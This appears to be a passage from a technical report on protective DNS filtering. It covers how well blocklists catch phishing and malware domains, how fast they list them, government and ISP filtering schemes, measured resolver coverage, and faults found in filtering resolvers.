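The results show that these lists are not substitutes for each other, but they don't show which is best, because nobody knows how many of the 1.79 million names were malicious. If the number was 3,200, the three lists together could have caught nearly all of them, and if it was 30,000, they missed at least nine tenths. HaGeZi's 2,907 matches could reflect better detection or more false alarms. The copies of the lists were four to twelve days older than the traffic, so they could not contain a phishing site that appeared that week, and a resolver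 with live updates might have blocked more. The study counted names, not lookups or people, so one match could represent a single visit or thousands.

Commercial and public filters have disagreed in much the same way. In *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection*, Nettersheim, Arlt and Rademacher (2024) sent 1,206,803 domains to the filtered resolvers of Quad9, Cisco and Cloudflare over two days in December 2023. Quad9 blocked 3,395, Cloudflare 2,229 and Cisco 472. Together they blocked 5,784 different domains, but only seven of these were blocked by all three. The domains came from crawls of popular websites and the advertising on them, so most were presumably harmless and the test covered mainly doubtful cases. Agreement on notorious phishing domains could have been much higher. The providers have also had three years to change their lists since then.

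The FBI's FUNNULL list allows a more direct check on what blocklists miss, because investigators had already tied every name on it to a criminal operation. Rose and Aaron found that only 56.6% of those names appeared on the blocklists they monitored, either before or after the FBI published the list. A resolver relying on those blocklists would have let through the remaining names, about 144,000 in total. Some of these may never have been used in an attack, but all were on a list that anyone could download.

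Blocklists can miss domains even within a single batch. FUNNULL registered .pink names in numerical order, and Rose and Aaron list fourteen of them between 22238.pink and 22322.pink. Half of the fourteen were on no blocklist, including 22302.pink, even though Spamhaus had found 22301.pink. Of the 442 "teleg" names that imitated Telegram, 77 had reached a blocklist. Rose and Aaron's sponsors include Spamhaus, SURBL and APWG, which might benefit from a finding that abuse is widespread but are unlikely to benefit from evidence that their own lists are incomplete.

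An operator could fill such gaps by also blocking names that seem to have been registered in the same batch as a listed name. ICANN researchers whom Rose and Aaron cite found about two more such names for every three on a blocklist. In .pink, Rose and Aaron's own method added 38% more names. They required the same registrar, the same hosting, closely spaced registration times and a shared naming pattern, and then checked every record by hand. With looser criteria, the operator would soon block unrelated customers who used the same registrar at about the same time.

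Plonka and colleagues object most to the lack of explanations. Neither the free lists nor the commercial services make it easy to find out why a name is listed, and without common categories nobody can compare them fairly. Providers have a reason for some secrecy, because a phisher who knows what triggered a listing can avoid it next time. That justifies hiding the detection method, but is a weak reason to withhold the date of the listing, the type of threat and a way to appeal. An operator needs those details when a customer complains about a mistaken block.

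### When the listing comes too late

A phishing attack can end before any blocklist includes its domain. PhishLabs' *Limited Impact of Blocklists and Browser Warnings* cites a study in which, on average, 21 hours passed between a phishing site's first victim and its last. The site appeared on industry blocklists nearly nine hours after the first victim's visit. These figures are older, but they give a sense of how much time there is to block a site.

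In a more recent measurement, Lim and colleagues found that the median time from registration to listing was 16.3 days for domains that criminals had registered themselves and 86 days for hacked legitimate domains. Both figures count from registration rather than from the start of an attack, so they may include weeks when a phisher left a domain unused or years when a hacked site was harmless. The median also varied widely with the organization imitated. It was 1.4 days for the US Postal Service and 440 days for Microsoft. Parcel scams like parcel-fee.example are therefore among those listed fastest, though 1.4 days is still longer than 21 hours.

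The choice of list can add days to this delay. For names that appeared on both APWG and another list, the median lag behind APWG was 2.3 days for PhishStats, 4.1 for OpenPhish and 4.4 for PhishTank. The median for Phishunt was 931 days, but this is probably an artefact of the collection dates. Lim and colleagues collected APWG's data from July 2021 and the other lists only from May 2024, so a name that APWG listed in 2021 would show a lag of years even if the other list had included it at the time. This may also inflate the shorter lags to some degree.

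An older analysis by the DNS Research Federation measured how long domains took to reach OpenPhish's list, counting from their first appearance in DNS traffic instead of their registration date. It found that 49% of the listed domains were added within 24 hours and 69% within four days. These percentages exclude domains that OpenPhish never listed.

Sharing reports helps only if the same domain is used against more than one organisation. According to DCNN's *Infoblox unveils 2025 DNS Threat Landscape Report* (2025), 95% of the threat-related domains that the security company Infoblox saw each appeared in only one customer's network. If that pattern holds more widely, most victims can't rely on another organisation having encountered the domain first.

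Late listings still have some value because some malicious domains are long-lived. Quad9's *Trends H1 2026 Cyber Insights* (2026) describes a fake support domain for Meta's verified accounts that drew more than 146 million blocked queries in the first half of 2026, a year after Quad9 first reported on it. Removing old entries to keep a list small would unblock such a domain.

Listing domains faster usually means checking them less. One compromise is to sort the evidence by strength. ISPCP's *Emerging DNS Abuse Trends and Mitigation Strategies*, a set of slides for ICANN's internet providers' group, describes a five-tier system in which software acts immediately on the strongest evidence and sends weaker cases for review. The slides concern action by registrars, but a blocklist publisher could work the same way.

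### Scoring a domain before it attacks

Automatic scoring tries to remove the delay by judging a domain before anyone reports it. Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues (2025), in *MANTIS*, built a system that looks at where a domain is hosted and ignores the content of its pages. It relies on the fact that criminals reuse servers. More than 80% of the addresses that hosted malicious domains on a given day had also done so during the previous week. MANTIS works like this:

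1. Each day it collects about 3,000 new malicious domains, mostly from links that at least five security scanners have flagged. It leaves out domains that look hacked.
2. It searches records of past DNS answers for other domains that recently used the same addresses.
3. It connects the domains, addresses and networks in a graph.
4. A neural network learns from the labelled domains in the graph and scores the unlabelled ones.

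Deniz and colleagues report that the system finds about 19,000 new malicious domains a day, days to weeks before they appear on popular blocklists. It catches 86.9% of malicious domains (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). They report a precision of 99.7%, which is the share of flagged domains that are malicious.

Precision depends on how common malicious domains are among the names scored. If *p* is that share, then

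```
precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))
```

In a general sample of domains, Deniz and colleagues found that 0.2% were malicious. Among domains near addresses that had hosted malicious ones the same day, the share was 6.3%. Putting their error rates into the formula gives very different results for the two groups:

| One million domains | Malicious | Caught | Innocent but flagged | Precision |
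|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sample | 2,000 | 1,738 | 998 | 64% |
| Near known malicious hosting | 63,000 | 54,747 | 937 | 98% |

If an operator ran the same classifier on every domain, one in three of the domains it flagged would be benign, which is why MANTIS starts from hosting infrastructure with a poor reputation. A vendor's false positive rate therefore means little unless the buyer also knows which domains the vendor scored.

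The test was probably easier than real use. The malicious examples were domains that several scanners had already flagged. For the innocent examples, Deniz and colleagues removed names that looked suspicious, including any that imitated a brand or ended in one of several disreputable top-level domains. Such a test leaves out cases like a real business with an odd name on a cheap top-level domain.

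A provider that uses slow scoring methods has to score domains before users look them up and publish the results as an ordinary list, because users will not wait for a page while its domain is classified. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (Magnusson, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which six machine-learning methods took between 2.77 and 5,320 seconds to classify domains.

### Blocking every new domain

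A simpler approach is to block every new domain for its first few days or weeks. This would have stopped parcel-fee.example, which was a week old when the texts went out. According to the ISPCP slides, over 65% of threat domains are brand-new, a figure that appears to come from security vendors. In the DNS Research Federation's older data, 63% of phishing domains were less than four days old. Interisle found in *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) that criminals had registered 77% of the domains used in phishing. Most of the rest had belonged to someone else first, so an age rule would seldom stop them.

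The operator needs a feed of new names to do this. Registries for generic top-level domains share their zone files about once a day, so a new name can go unlisted for many hours. In *DarkDNS*, Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) released a public live feed to help researchers find abuse sooner. Many country-code registries publish little or nothing, so some providers use the date a name first appears in DNS traffic. An old domain with no earlier traffic then counts as new.

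Most of the names that such a rule blocks are not known to be malicious. Infoblox's *The Cybercrime Machine* (2026) rates nearly 25% of 120 million newly observed domains as high or critical risk. Rose and Aaron estimate that 10% to 20% of generic names created in 2025 are malicious, where the lower figure counts names already on blocklists and the higher is a projection. On these estimates, 75% to 90% of the blocked names are innocent or at least unproven. Many are empty, and nobody will miss them. Others belong to new shops, event sites and emergency appeals, which may need visitors most in their first week. The block also affects a new company's email.

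CircleID's *The Latest DNS Threat Landscape* argues for blocking new domains and reports that the new-domain category accounted for more queries than either malware or phishing. That shows how much traffic the category covers, but not how much of it was dangerous.

Criminals can also wait out a block on new domains. Rose and Aaron report that 2.32 million domains created in 2024 first reached blocklists between June and December 2025, when they were at least five months old. At the end of 2025, one registrar created more than a million .bond names, nearly all meaningless strings, at about 75 cents each. Blocklists began adding them faster in late March 2026, long after a 30-day block would have expired. Waiting costs a phisher little at that price, but a phisher who waits can't replace a blocked name with one bought the same day.

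Blocking all new domains makes sense for a company that has someone to handle exceptions quickly, and perhaps for machines that only contact a few known services. For a public resolver or an internet provider, it would block too many legitimate sites. Age works better there as one factor in a score, so that the resolver blocks a new domain on an IP address that hosts many phishing sites but still allows a new bakery's website.

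### Algorithm-generated names and fast flux

Malware that generates its own domain names, as Conficker did, usually computes them from the date. The botnet's operator runs the same algorithm, registers one of the day's names and waits for the infected machines to look it up. If analysts recover the algorithm from a sample, they can calculate future names and add them to the blocklist before they are used.

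Without a sample, a classifier has to recognise the names from their structure and from the way machines look them up. Magnusson notes that this can work even on a name that appears only once. But unusual spelling is weak evidence. Lim and colleagues compared domains already on phishing lists with a list of English words, and labelled 28.2% of the domains as random-looking. In ordinary traffic, the same test could flag acronyms and names in other languages. A burst of failed lookups from one machine is better evidence, because malware has to try many unregistered names before it finds the right one.

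Fast flux also leaves traces in DNS traffic that can help a provider find names not yet on any list. In the April 2025 advisory, NSA and its partner agencies ask protective DNS providers to develop "accurate, reliable, and timely" detection and to block what they find. They recommend searching query logs for names with many, frequently changing addresses, unusually short TTLs and inconsistent locations, then comparing the results with threat feeds and phishing reports. They also ask providers to tell customers promptly about confirmed malicious activity and to share the domains and addresses with other defenders.

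The advisory sets no thresholds or acceptable error rates, and the agencies acknowledge that malicious fast flux is still difficult to tell from legitimate traffic. They suggest putting expected content delivery networks on an allowlist to avoid blocking them by mistake. They also warn customers not to assume that their protective DNS provider blocks fast flux, and advise them to ask.

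## Putting users behind a filtering resolver: who is covered

Most people never change the resolver their network gives them. Huston (2026), in *Centrality in the DNS*, estimated that about 65% of the world's users send lookups to a resolver on their own network, usually their internet provider's, the same share as in 2022.

Blocking parcel-fee.example for a large number of people therefore requires persuading whoever runs their network to use a filtering resolver. A government can order its departments to use one, an internet provider can switch one on for its customers, and an employer can do the same for its staff. People can also choose a filtering resolver themselves, but they have to know that such services exist and change a setting.

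### Government services

The UK's Protective DNS is compulsory only for central government departments. The NCSC also offers it free to local councils, devolved administrations, the emergency services, the health service and the Ministry of Defence. In 2024 it was piloting the service with social housing providers. Most private companies can't join.

Before the filter protects an eligible organisation, its network manager must register for the service and NCSC must add the organisation's IP addresses to a list of permitted networks. The manager then points the organisation's own resolvers at the service. Laptops used outside the office need an extra app that sends their lookups to the service over encrypted DNS. Schools have their own version and can apply through their local authority or academy trust, or directly to NCSC.

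NCSC (2022) reported that enrolment had risen from 928 organisations to 1,140, and Horton (2024), in *NCSC awards PDNS delivery to Cloudflare*, put the number at more than 1,400. An organisation can be a small district council or a hospital group with thousands of staff, so it is hard to tell from these counts how many people the service covers. Nominet's *Two years of Active Cyber Defence* gives an older head count of about 1.4 million public employees at the end of 2018, twelve times as many as at the start of that year. Nominet ran the service until 2024, when Cloudflare and the consultancy Accenture took over on a three-year contract.

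The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a similar service for civilian federal agencies. Federal law requires its parent department to give agencies ways to detect and stop attacks in their network traffic, and the resolver is one of those ways. CISA's *Protective Domain Name System Resolver* describes it as the successor to an older federal filter. According to CISA's *Protective Domain Name System Resolver Service Fact Sheet* (2024), more than 104 agencies joined between September 2022 and July 2024. The service can also cover phones and laptops outside the office, as well as cloud servers.

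CISA has begun to offer the filter outside the federal government. GovCIO Media's *This CISA Program Blocked Over 1B Threats to Critical Networks* puts the number of agencies at over 110 and reports a pilot with organisations in health care, water supply and power generation. Officials also mentioned schools as users. The article gives no number for the hospitals, schools or utilities taking part, so it is hard to tell whether this is a small trial or a substantial extension.

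An organisation that joins also shares a record of its lookups with the government. CISA keeps the logs for up to six months, then in cloud storage for another three years, and both CISA and the agencies can search them. The logs help CISA trace one attack across many agencies, but having to share them might deter a private hospital that would otherwise want the filter.

### Filtering by default at the internet provider

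Share and Defend, another NCSC scheme, covers far more people, and they don't have to do anything to be protected. NCSC sends telecoms companies alerts about malicious websites, which BT (2025) describes as near real-time, and the companies can then block the sites for their customers. The scheme protected 46 million mobile and 12 million fixed-line customers, according to Computer Weekly's *BT has now blocked over a billion clicks to malicious websites* (April 2026). The partners include BT, its mobile network EE, VodafoneThree and the broadband wholesaler PXC. Jisc, which runs the network for British universities and colleges, also uses the service.

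The alerts draw on several of the sources that blocklists use. They come from NCSC's private threat feeds, businesses (including an alliance of financial firms), Protective DNS, takedown notices and phishing sites that the public has reported. If enough recipients of the parcel text forwarded it to NCSC, the participating providers could learn of parcel-fee.example even if none of them had found it.

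The blocking is automatic, Sims reports in *Government's Share and Defend service disrupts online crime*, so customers don't have to sign up. Share and Defend had been running for less than a year when the security minister publicised its results on 3 December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. Protective DNS had taken almost seven years to enrol 1,400 organisations, each of which had to reconfigure its own network. Share and Defend reached tens of millions of customers much sooner because a few companies made the decision for all of them.

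The two customer figures don't add up to 58 million protected people, because many people have both a mobile contract and home broadband, and one fixed line can serve a whole family. Protection may also vary, because each provider decides which reported sites to block. Computer Weekly doesn't say whether the providers block at the resolver or elsewhere in their networks, so some customers may have a different kind of filter.

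Money is one obstacle to default filtering. Huston points out that neither users nor domain owners pay for recursive lookups, so a provider that adds a filter has to pay for threat data and handle complaints without an obvious source of revenue. Some filtering services charge, but Huston considers their customers too specialised to affect the wider market. A government can lower the cost by supplying the threat data, as the NCSC does.

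The European Union took a related approach with DNS4EU, which it co-funded from 2023 to 2025. The Czech security company Whalebone leads the consortium of 13 core members from ten countries. DNS4EU is best known for the free public resolver it launched in June 2025, but it also offers a service for governments and one that telecoms companies can build into their own networks. It aims to protect 100 million people across all three services. The telecoms service is probably its best chance of reaching that number, since one contract can cover millions of customers.

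Default filtering also has critics. Badiei argues in *Why DNS Resolvers Are the Next Internet Frontline* that DNS blocking leaves people with a broken link and no explanation. She would prefer browser warnings and filters that households set themselves. Where a block is unavoidable, she wants a notice that gives the reason and a way to appeal. Her main concern is government censorship, but the objection also applies to a security filter that customers don't know about.

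A browser warning could stop someone from entering card details at parcel-fee.example, but it wouldn't stop malware from contacting its command-and-control server, because malware can look up a name without a browser. Filters that households must set up themselves protect only the households that do so. A default filter with a clear notice and an easy way to switch it off would address much of Badiei's objection and still cover people who never open their network settings.

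### Employers' networks

An employer can set the resolver on every work device and require staff to accept blocking as a condition of using the network. Plonka and colleagues note that many enterprises and institutions now use protective DNS. Some buy it from a security company and others load feeds into their own resolvers, so there is no central register for counting them.

Businesses are also more likely than households to replace their internet provider's resolver. Huston found that business networks used outside public resolvers far more, and that Google's share peaked on weekdays. These findings don't measure how many businesses filter, since a company can use Google's resolver just for its speed and reliability.

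An employer's filter doesn't cover an employee's personal phone on a mobile connection. A work laptop also loses protection at home unless it sends its lookups through the company's VPN or runs an app like the one the NCSC provides.

### Choosing a filter yourself

Anyone can put a device behind Quad9 by entering 9.9.9.9 in its network settings, or cover a whole home by entering it in the router's settings. But in May 2026, more than eight years after Quad9 launched, fewer than 1% of the world's internet users were using it.

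Quad9's exact share is uncertain because two versions of the same article disagree. Huston's own version gives 0.9%, while APNIC's *Centrality in the Internet’s names* (2026) gives 0.2%. Four years earlier, APNIC's *Looking at centrality in the DNS* (2022) put the share at 0.05%. Huston's table shows a rise of 0.85 percentage points, which fits 0.9%. APNIC's table shows a rise of 1.5 points, which fits 0.2% if 1.5 is a misprint for 0.15. Either way, Quad9's share has grown severalfold from a very low base.

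After nearly a year, DNS4EU's public resolver had about 0.1% of the world's internet users, or roughly six million people if there are six billion in total. Not all of them have a threat filter, because one of the resolver's five versions is unfiltered. The other four block malicious sites, and some also block advertising or content unsuitable for children.

Slow lookups don't seem to be the main reason for the low take-up. In *Analysis of DNS4EU with RIPE Atlas*, Semenyaka and Hovsepyan (2026) tested the service from small measurement devices that volunteers host around the world. They found no difference in median speed between the unfiltered version and the versions that filter advertising or protect children. In spring 2026, 11.2% of their DNS4EU tests failed, compared with 10.4% for Google and 10.6% for Cloudflare. They judged the project already quite mature, but found that its coverage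 within Europe lagged behind the American services and its IPv6 support needed work.

CIRA, Canada's .ca registry, offers a free resolver called Canadian Shield. APNIC Labs' *Use of DNS Resolvers for World (XA)* tracks it separately, but it does not appear in Huston's table of the leading public resolvers, where the smallest entry is 0.1%. That table is a poor measure of a national service's reach, since even a large share of Canadians would be a small share of the world. APNIC Labs also tracks resolvers run by the Czech and Taiwanese registries, but national resolvers do not necessarily block threats.

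The most popular public resolvers don't filter threats at their main addresses. Google's resolver serves 14.6% of the world's users and Cloudflare's serves 5.2%. Cloudflare provides its malware filter at a separate address. If Google blocked threats by default, it could cover several times as many people as Quad9, OpenDNS and DNS4EU combined, although some users who want unfiltered answers would leave.

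### Eligible, enrolled and filtered

Coverage figures can refer to three groups. People or organisations are eligible if a service would accept them, and enrolled if they have joined or their provider has joined for them. They are filtered only if their lookups reach a resolver that blocks threats.

| Service | Eligible | Enrolled | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Protective DNS | Most of the public sector | More than 1,400 organisations (2024) | About 1.4 million employees (2018) |
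| Share and Defend | Customers of participating providers | 46 million mobile and 12 million fixed-line customers (2026) | Unknown, since providers choose what to block |
| CISA's service | Civilian federal agencies, some outside organisations | More than 104 agencies (July 2024) | No published count of people |
| DNS4EU public resolver | Anyone, with EU citizens as the intended users | No enrolment needed | Up to about 0.1% of users worldwide (2026) |
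| Quad9 | Anyone | No enrolment needed | Between about 0.2% and 0.9% of users worldwide (2026) |

An enrolled organisation can still send some lookups to other resolvers. NCSC recommends configuring a backup resolver from another company in case Protective DNS fails. If the backup doesn't filter, it won't block a phishing link that someone taps during an outage. NCSC provides a test page that shows whether a device is using the service, so an administrator can open it on several devices, including a laptop at home, to see which are covered.

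Home devices can also be set to use both filtering and non-filtering resolvers. Huston reports that in about 60% of tests, the user's lookup reached two or more recursive resolvers. If someone lists Quad9 first and Google second, the device may accept whichever answer arrives first. A reply that the name does not exist normally ends the search, but if the filter doesn't reply or returns a server error, the device may try the next resolver on its list. Filtering is therefore reliable only if every listed resolver blocks threats.

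### How APNIC counts the users of each resolver

The worldwide shares come from an experiment by APNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNS over IPv6* (2026) and ICANN's *ITHI M5* explain the method:

1. APNIC buys advertising space through Google. Each advertisement contains a script that runs in the viewer's browser.
2. The script asks the browser to fetch a web address containing a name that APNIC has created for that viewer alone.
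3. No resolver can have the new name in its cache, so the viewer's resolver has to ask APNIC's authoritative server.
4. That server records the address of the resolver, and APNIC's web server records the address of the viewer.
5. APNIC matches the two records and works out whether the resolver belongs to a known public service, to the viewer's own network or to another network.
6. To estimate shares of users, APNIC gives each country a weight, which is its number of internet users divided by the number of advertisements shown there.

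The viewer doesn't have to click, and APNIC reaches millions of people a day this way. The method counts users rather than lookups, so a server that makes thousands of queries a minute doesn't distort the result.

The sample is large but uneven across countries. ICANN found that in May 2022 APNIC collected 2.4 times as many samples per inhabitant in Indonesia as in the United States. The US rate was 7.8 times China's and more than 300 times Russia's. Weighting can correct Russia's share of the world total, but it can't correct for any differences between the few Russians who still see Google's advertisements and the rest of the country.

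People who block ads may also be missing from the sample, and they may be more likely to have changed their resolver. Two of DNS4EU's versions block ads. APNIC could therefore be undercounting the people who choose a filter, though probably not by enough to turn 1% into 10%.

APNIC also can't always tell who chose the resolver. Badiei notes in *Is Big DNS Taking Over?* that many internet providers redirect their customers' lookups to the large public services to save the cost of running their own. APNIC counts those customers as users of Google or Cloudflare even though they didn't choose the service. This redirection could explain some of the use of public resolvers in parts of Africa, where they are the main kind in use. Badiei suggests another explanation, that people in countries with less press freedom use public resolvers to avoid censorship. Both could be true, and APNIC's data do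 not separate them.

### Has the use of public resolvers halved?

Aaron told ICANN's internet providers' group in May 2026 that about 21% of the world's users rely on public resolvers. Badiei, writing for the Internet Society, reported that the share fell from about one in five in 2022 to less than one in ten in 2024. Her analysis also used APNIC's data, so the two claims should be compatible.

Huston's figures support Aaron, with public resolvers at 20.0% in November 2022 and 21.7% in May 2026. If the share fell below 10% in 2024, it then more than doubled within about two years, which seems unlikely for a setting that most people never change.

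Badiei called her analysis preliminary. Digital Medusa's *Is Big DNS Taking Over?*, a set of slides on the same research, says only that use had halved "in many regions". Her later article includes a chart of only the five largest public resolvers, but leaving out the smaller services cannot explain the gap, because Google alone had 14.0% in 2022 and 14.6% in 2026.

A change in counting method is a more plausible explanation. APNIC Labs publishes three versions of its data. One counts only the first resolver to contact APNIC's server, and another counts every resolver involved in a single lookup. For the third, the server deliberately returns an error so that the device tries all its configured resolvers. Someone with Google as a backup resolver may appear as a Google user in the third version but not in the first.

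The choice can change the result considerably. Huston (2022), in *The DNS Resolver Landscape*, put Google at 25% in May 2022, and his article that November put it at 14%. Comparing an early figure from one version with a later figure from another could show a steep fall even if nobody had changed resolver. Badiei doesn't specify in either of her articles which version she used, so this remains a guess.

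Part of the fall may reflect a real change in Europe. In *DNS Centrality*, Huston (2024) compared Google's share in the EU in December 2021 and February 2024 under the heading "EU pressure on ISPs!" Badiei also suspects that regulation played a part. But a change in Europe alone would not halve the world total, and the 2026 figures show no lasting drop.

Public resolvers have a much larger share when queries are counted instead of users. CircleID's *Analysis of 7.5 Trillion DNS Queries Reveals Public Resolvers Dominate the Internet* (2023) reports that they sent nearly 60% of the queries that reached customers of the DNS company NS1. Amazon's cloud service accounted for 16%, which suggests that much of the traffic came from servers rather than people. Badiei describes her one-in-five figure as a share of queries, but she probably meant users, since it matches APNIC's share of users for 2022.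 For estimating how many people a filter could protect, 21.7% is the best available figure.

### How many people a threat-blocking resolver protects

Nobody knows what share of the world's users are behind a resolver that blocks threats. APNIC's test uses a harmless domain name, which a filtering resolver answers just as an unfiltered one does. Customers of an internet provider that filters for everyone therefore appear in the data only as users of its resolver. The 65% of users whose resolver is on their own network include people with a good filter and people with none.

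The public services Quad9, OpenDNS and DNS4EU together have between 1.1% and 1.8% of users, depending on which figure for Quad9 is right. This range may be slightly too high, because DNS4EU and Quad9 both offer unfiltered versions and one person can use two services. If all 46 million mobile customers in Share and Defend had a filtering resolver, they would add about 0.8 percentage points. The true total is probably well above these few percent, since many employers and providers filter without publishing numbers.

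Researchers could measure coverage more directly by placing a harmless test domain on the main blocklists and having an advertisement's script look it up alongside an ordinary domain. If only the ordinary domain resolved, the viewer would probably be behind a filter. The list providers would have to cooperate, and the test would miss resolvers that used other lists, but it would give a minimum figure for coverage.

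In slides for SSAC, Aaron makes a much broader claim, that DNS blocking protects "most Internet users and organizations". This is compatible with the small numbers above because it covers more than resolvers. Aaron notes that all major email providers and the major web browsers also use lists of dangerous domains. By that definition, almost anyone with a mainstream email account has some protection.

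An email provider can reject a message that contains a listed domain, and a browser can show a warning before it opens the page. The link to parcel-fee.example arrives by text message, so an email filter doesn't check it. The recipient's browser may still warn them if its list includes the domain, but a filtering resolver would also block the lookup if the link opened in another app.

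## Testing the filter and measuring what it prevents

A device that uses a filtering resolver can still reach a malicious domain such as parcel-fee.example if the blocklist lacks the name or the resolver applies its rules incorrectly. An operator can test for both problems by sending lookups and reading the answers. Measuring whether blocking prevents harm is much harder, because nobody sees what would have happened if a blocked lookup had succeeded.

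### Finding the filters among 193,888 resolvers

Most filtering services keep their blocklists secret, so an outsider can only send them names and see what comes back. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Implementation and Security Implications of Protective DNS Services* (2024), did this on a large scale:

1. They pooled seven public blocklists containing 5.2 million names. They kept the names that at least two lists had flagged and that VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security scanners, also rated as highly malicious. From the 36,533 that remained they drew 10,000 at random, then added 100 popular sites as a control.
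2. In February and March 2022 they scanned the internet for servers that answered DNS queries. They dropped any that stopped responding during those two months, since many of these were probably home routers. After further checks they had 193,888 stable resolvers.
3. From rented servers in the United States, Britain and Japan, they asked each resolver for the address of every name. They repeated each question three times and the whole scan six times.
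4. They compared the answers with those of the domain's authoritative servers and with an archive of past DNS answers. They needed the archive because malicious domains change address so often. If the resolver gave an address on a network that neither source connected with the domain, they counted the answer as altered.

Governments alter DNS answers to censor websites, and criminals hijack lookups to steal traffic, so an altered answer doesn't prove that the resolver is protecting anyone. To detect censorship, Liu and colleagues sent test lookups to an address on the resolver's network where no DNS server was running. If an answer came back, some other equipment must have forged it, and they ignored that name for that resolver. To rule out hijacking, they counted an alteration only if it appeared at all three of their servers, because a hijacker is unlikely to control three separate routes.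 Names that the authorities had already seized weren't miscounted as alterations by the resolver, because the names' authoritative servers gave out the changed address.

Resolvers also return wrong answers by accident. In a trial on 42 well-known providers, resolvers that advertise a filter altered the answers for an average of 302 of the 10,000 malicious names. Those that don't advertise one altered an average of 33, apparently because of network failures. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a resolver as a filter only if it altered the answers for more than 50 names.

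They report that the test found 98% of the known filters with this threshold but only 54% with a threshold of 100, because many well-known filters altered only slightly more than 50 names. They also report that a threshold of 30 found only 76%, which can't be right on the usual definition, because lowering the threshold can only add resolvers.

Liu and colleagues counted 17,601 filtering resolvers in 117 countries, or 9.1% of those tested. The rate was 21.6% in the United States, 4.5% in China and 1.1% in Russia. They treat the total as a minimum, because testing with their 10,000 domain names would miss a resolver that used very different blocklists. The total may also include some resolvers used for censorship. The largest cluster of matching resolvers, which blocked adult sites as well as malware, was in Oman, where the state filters the web extensively. The study left out resolvers that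 serve only their own network's customers, so the 9.1% does not measure the share of users with a filter.

### How much the filters block

| Malicious names blocked, out of 10,000 | Well-known filtering resolvers | All filtering resolvers found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 43% | 16% |
| 100 to 500 | 23% | 27% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 11% | 30% |
| More than 1,000 | 23% | 27% |

Nearly three quarters of the filters blocked at most a tenth of the names. The well-known ones blocked the fewest, which Liu and colleagues attribute to caution, since a mistaken block by a large service affects many people. The distribution is more reliable than the study's averages, because the average works out to about 1,800 blocked names per resolver in one breakdown and fewer than 550 in another.

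A filter that blocked 500 of the 10,000 test names did not necessarily leave its users exposed to the other 9,500. Public blocklists keep many old entries, and 2,252 of the test names no longer resolved. A good filter may have removed those names from its list. If it still blocked them by replying that they did not exist, the test could not detect the block, because an unfiltered resolver would have given the same reply.

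The choice of test names can also make a filter look better than it is. Quad9's *DNS Blocking Effectiveness* describes an outside test in which the service blocked more than 97% of the malicious hosts, but acknowledges that one of Quad9's suppliers appeared to be taking in the same list the testers used. The test therefore showed mainly that Quad9 had a copy of the list, and was much weaker evidence of how it would handle new phishing sites.

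Liu and colleagues also compared the well-known blocklists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of names that both services block divided by the number that at least one blocks. Identical lists score 1. SkyDNS and SafeDNS scored 0.99 and seem to be the same service sold in different countries. Quad9 scored above 0.80 with three Chinese services, Ali DNS, DNSPod and 114 DNS.

That is far more agreement than Nettersheim and colleagues found among Quad9, Cisco and Cloudflare, probably largely because the two studies tested different kinds of names. Every malicious name in Liu and colleagues' sample was on at least two public lists, so any service that used public lists was likely to have it. Nettersheim and colleagues tested mainly doubtful cases.

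Filtering had little effect on speed. Eight providers offered both a filtered and an unfiltered resolver. For six of them, the two resolvers' median response times for cached answers differed by less than 2 milliseconds. When the answer was not cached, blocked names got faster replies than other names, presumably because many filters skip the real lookup.

### Faults in the filters

A resolver can fail to block a domain that is on its blocklist. Liu and colleagues found that 13 well-known providers filtered only some types of record. They blocked lookups of a domain's IP address, for example, but gave the true answer to lookups of its text record. Most phishing victims would still be safe, because browsers need an address, but malware can read instructions that attackers put in a text record.

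Another 105 resolvers returned both the false address and the true one in the same reply. The user's device may pick either, so the block may not work. Liu and colleagues suspect the operators did this on purpose, to limit the damage when they block a harmless site.

Some filters could put their users at greater risk, because 26 resolvers redirected blocked lookups to a destination that an outsider could take over. In 21 cases the destination was a cloud server's address that its former user appeared to have given up, and in five it was a domain name that anyone could have registered. A criminal who acquired either would receive the visitors the filter was supposed to protect.

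The last fault is that 28 resolvers stopped answering a sender altogether, even for ordinary sites, after a burst of lookups for malicious names. This might contain an infected machine, but an attacker can easily forge the source address of a DNS query and get the resolver to refuse someone else. Liu and colleagues tested this only against their own machines, and used other machines to confirm that the resolvers were still working. Seven of the 28 belonged to well-known providers. Six of those refused service for about 15 minutes and the seventh for up to 12 hours.

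The last three faults affected at most 159 of the 17,601 filters, or less than 1%. The gap in record types looks more widespread, since 13 of the better-known services had it. Liu and colleagues reported the problems to 14 providers, and Verisign, Neustar and ControlD were discussing fixes when the study came out. The scans are more than four years old, so an operator would need to test a given service to know whether it still has these faults.

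Four of the same researchers later turned the findings into advice. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations for Protective DNS Server Operators*, a draft written for the IETF, recommend that operators:

- apply each block to every record type, and never include the original record in the reply;
- give the same protection over IPv6 and encrypted DNS as over ordinary lookups;
- check regularly that they still control the addresses and domain names used for redirection;
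- answer a suspicious burst of lookups with an oversized reply, to force the client onto TCP and so defeat forged addresses;
- tell users why a name is blocked, through a warning page or an error code, and give them a way to appeal.

Few filter operators accepted complaints about blocked domains in 2022. Liu and colleagues found 577 addresses to which filters redirected blocked lookups. Only 162 displayed a notice about the block, and 14 of those accepted complaints.

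To avoid wrong blocks, Duan and colleagues also advise against rules that cover all of a domain's subdomains. This advice is more debatable, because it is right for a hosting service with many innocent customers but would be a mistake for parcel-fee.example, where the phisher controls every subdomain.

They also suggest returning to unfiltered lookups if a remote blocklist becomes unavailable. For a public service, this is probably better than leaving everyone offline. But users couldn't tell that the filter was off, so the operator needs an alarm.

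Duan and colleagues submitted the draft as individuals, and it expired in July 2026 without becoming an RFC. It has no official standing, but much of its advice takes little effort to follow.

### Why counts of blocked lookups mislead

Filtering services usually report their success as a number of blocked lookups. Quad9's *Trends H1 2026* reports more than 14 billion blocked lookups for just 50 domains in the first half of the year. Quad9 warns that these are lookups, not infected devices, and a single device can make millions of them.

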